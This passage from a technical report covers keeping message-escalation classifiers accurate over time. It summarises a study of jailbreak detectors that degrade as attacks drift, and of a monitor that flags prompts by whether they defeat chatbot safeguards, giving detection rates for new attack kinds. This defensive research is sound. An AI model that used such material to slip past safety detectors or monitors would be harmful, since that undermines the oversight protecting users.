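The comparison between the hard mix and the random sample is uncertain. About half of the Civil Comments test set appears to be toxic, so at a recall of 0.8501, undetected toxic comments should make up about 7.5% of all comments, but the paper reports 5.0% for the random sample. The corresponding DynaHate figure doesn't fit its recall either.

The hard mix also requires more than 800 labels, because someone must know which comments are toxic to pick out the toxic ones with low scores. In the DynaHate test, the team divided 3,000 labelled comments equally between choosing examples and setting the threshold. An escalation service would need the searches described above to find such examples, because its reviewers never open those messages.

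### Retraining on the gate's own labels

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector can keep up with change without new human labels. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests to chatbots, dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

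They then tried *self-training*. Each week, the team used the current detector to label the new messages, added them to the training data, and trained the next detector. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same improvement as retraining with human labels for every message. It worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each detector to label nearly all of the following week's messages correctly.

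It worked less well under other conditions. The table shows recall for detectors retrained in different ways. The detector in the last row was a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, a common design for escalation gates.

| Starting labels and schedule | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Self-training | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
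| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month, weekly, small classifier | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Self-training made the small classifier slightly worse. It improved the main detector when it used all of each week's messages, but not when it used only the most uncertain half. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main detector's recall was 98.0% without retraining, 99.8% with all the messages, and 97.8% with the most uncertain half.

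The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be on a live service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated daily samples drawn from 76 texts on an archived website, with popular texts drawn more often. Each text appears about 40 times on average, combined with different requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. The harmless requests came from real users, but the mixture is not a record of one service's traffic.

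Self-training can't correct errors that the detector makes confidently, because it uses them as training labels. Reviewing only escalated messages creates a similar feedback loop.

To find new kinds of attack, the team built a separate monitor that classifies messages by their effects. When a request leads a chatbot to give a harmful reply, the monitor tests whether the same wording would also defeat the chatbot's safeguards on other requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset that had produced a harmful reply. The self-trained detector was better on familiar attacks, but the monitor did much better on two kinds absent from the data. Among those that produced a harmful reply, the monitor found 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the detector found 10% and 14%.

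This is good evidence for using a second signal that doesn't depend on wording. A crisis line has no equivalent test, since it can't learn from a chatbot's reply whether a person is in danger. Outcomes and follow-up calls are the closest substitutes, but they are slower. Piet and colleagues also suggest analysts could review the monitor's discoveries and add them to the detector's training data.

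### Testing the new gate

A service should test the retrained gate separately on new and old kinds of high-risk message, because retraining may have made it worse at catching the old ones. The DriftGuard results cover only the newer comments, so they don't show whether performance on older ones fell. Suppose retraining raises recall on heart-pill messages from 10% to 80% but lowers it on familiar messages from 95% to 90%. The gate would catch 700 more heart-pill messages a month and miss 250 more familiar ones. It would catch more high-risk messages overall, but it would be twice as likely as before to miss a message from someone with suicidal thoughts.

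With 2,000 familiar high-risk messages in the test set, recall has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a fall of two points would be clear. With 50 heart-pill messages and a recall of 80%, the standard error is nearly six points. The service could accept that uncertainty at first and keep adding examples. An automatic acceptance test has the same problem with small samples. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, 79% of episodes ended in an accepted update, but for this reason that figure is not a reliable success rate for a live gate.

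Staff should test the new gate separately on ordinary traffic, because if the false-positive rate rose by one percentage point, reviewers would get about 9,900 more messages a month. Staff can run the new gate silently beside the old one for a week and compare which messages each would escalate. They should keep the old gate available in case the new one fails after release.

### Resetting the monitors

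A new gate scores the same messages differently, so a monitor that compares its scores with the old gate's will raise an alarm immediately. Staff need to run the new gate on the stored reference messages and use those scores as the new baseline. They should also reset running totals such as CUSUM to zero and recalculate the alarm thresholds for the new scores.

The expected number of misses also changes. If the repaired gate still misses 200 heart-pill messages a month along with the usual 250 familiar ones, an audit of 3,000 unescalated messages will find about 1.4 misses on average instead of 0.8. With the old settings, the audit's CUSUM would raise an alarm about once every 15 months instead of once every nine years, even if nothing else changed.

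As with a rolling reference sample, staff should add recent traffic to the reference only after investigating it. They should also keep a copy of the original sample and rescore it with each new gate.
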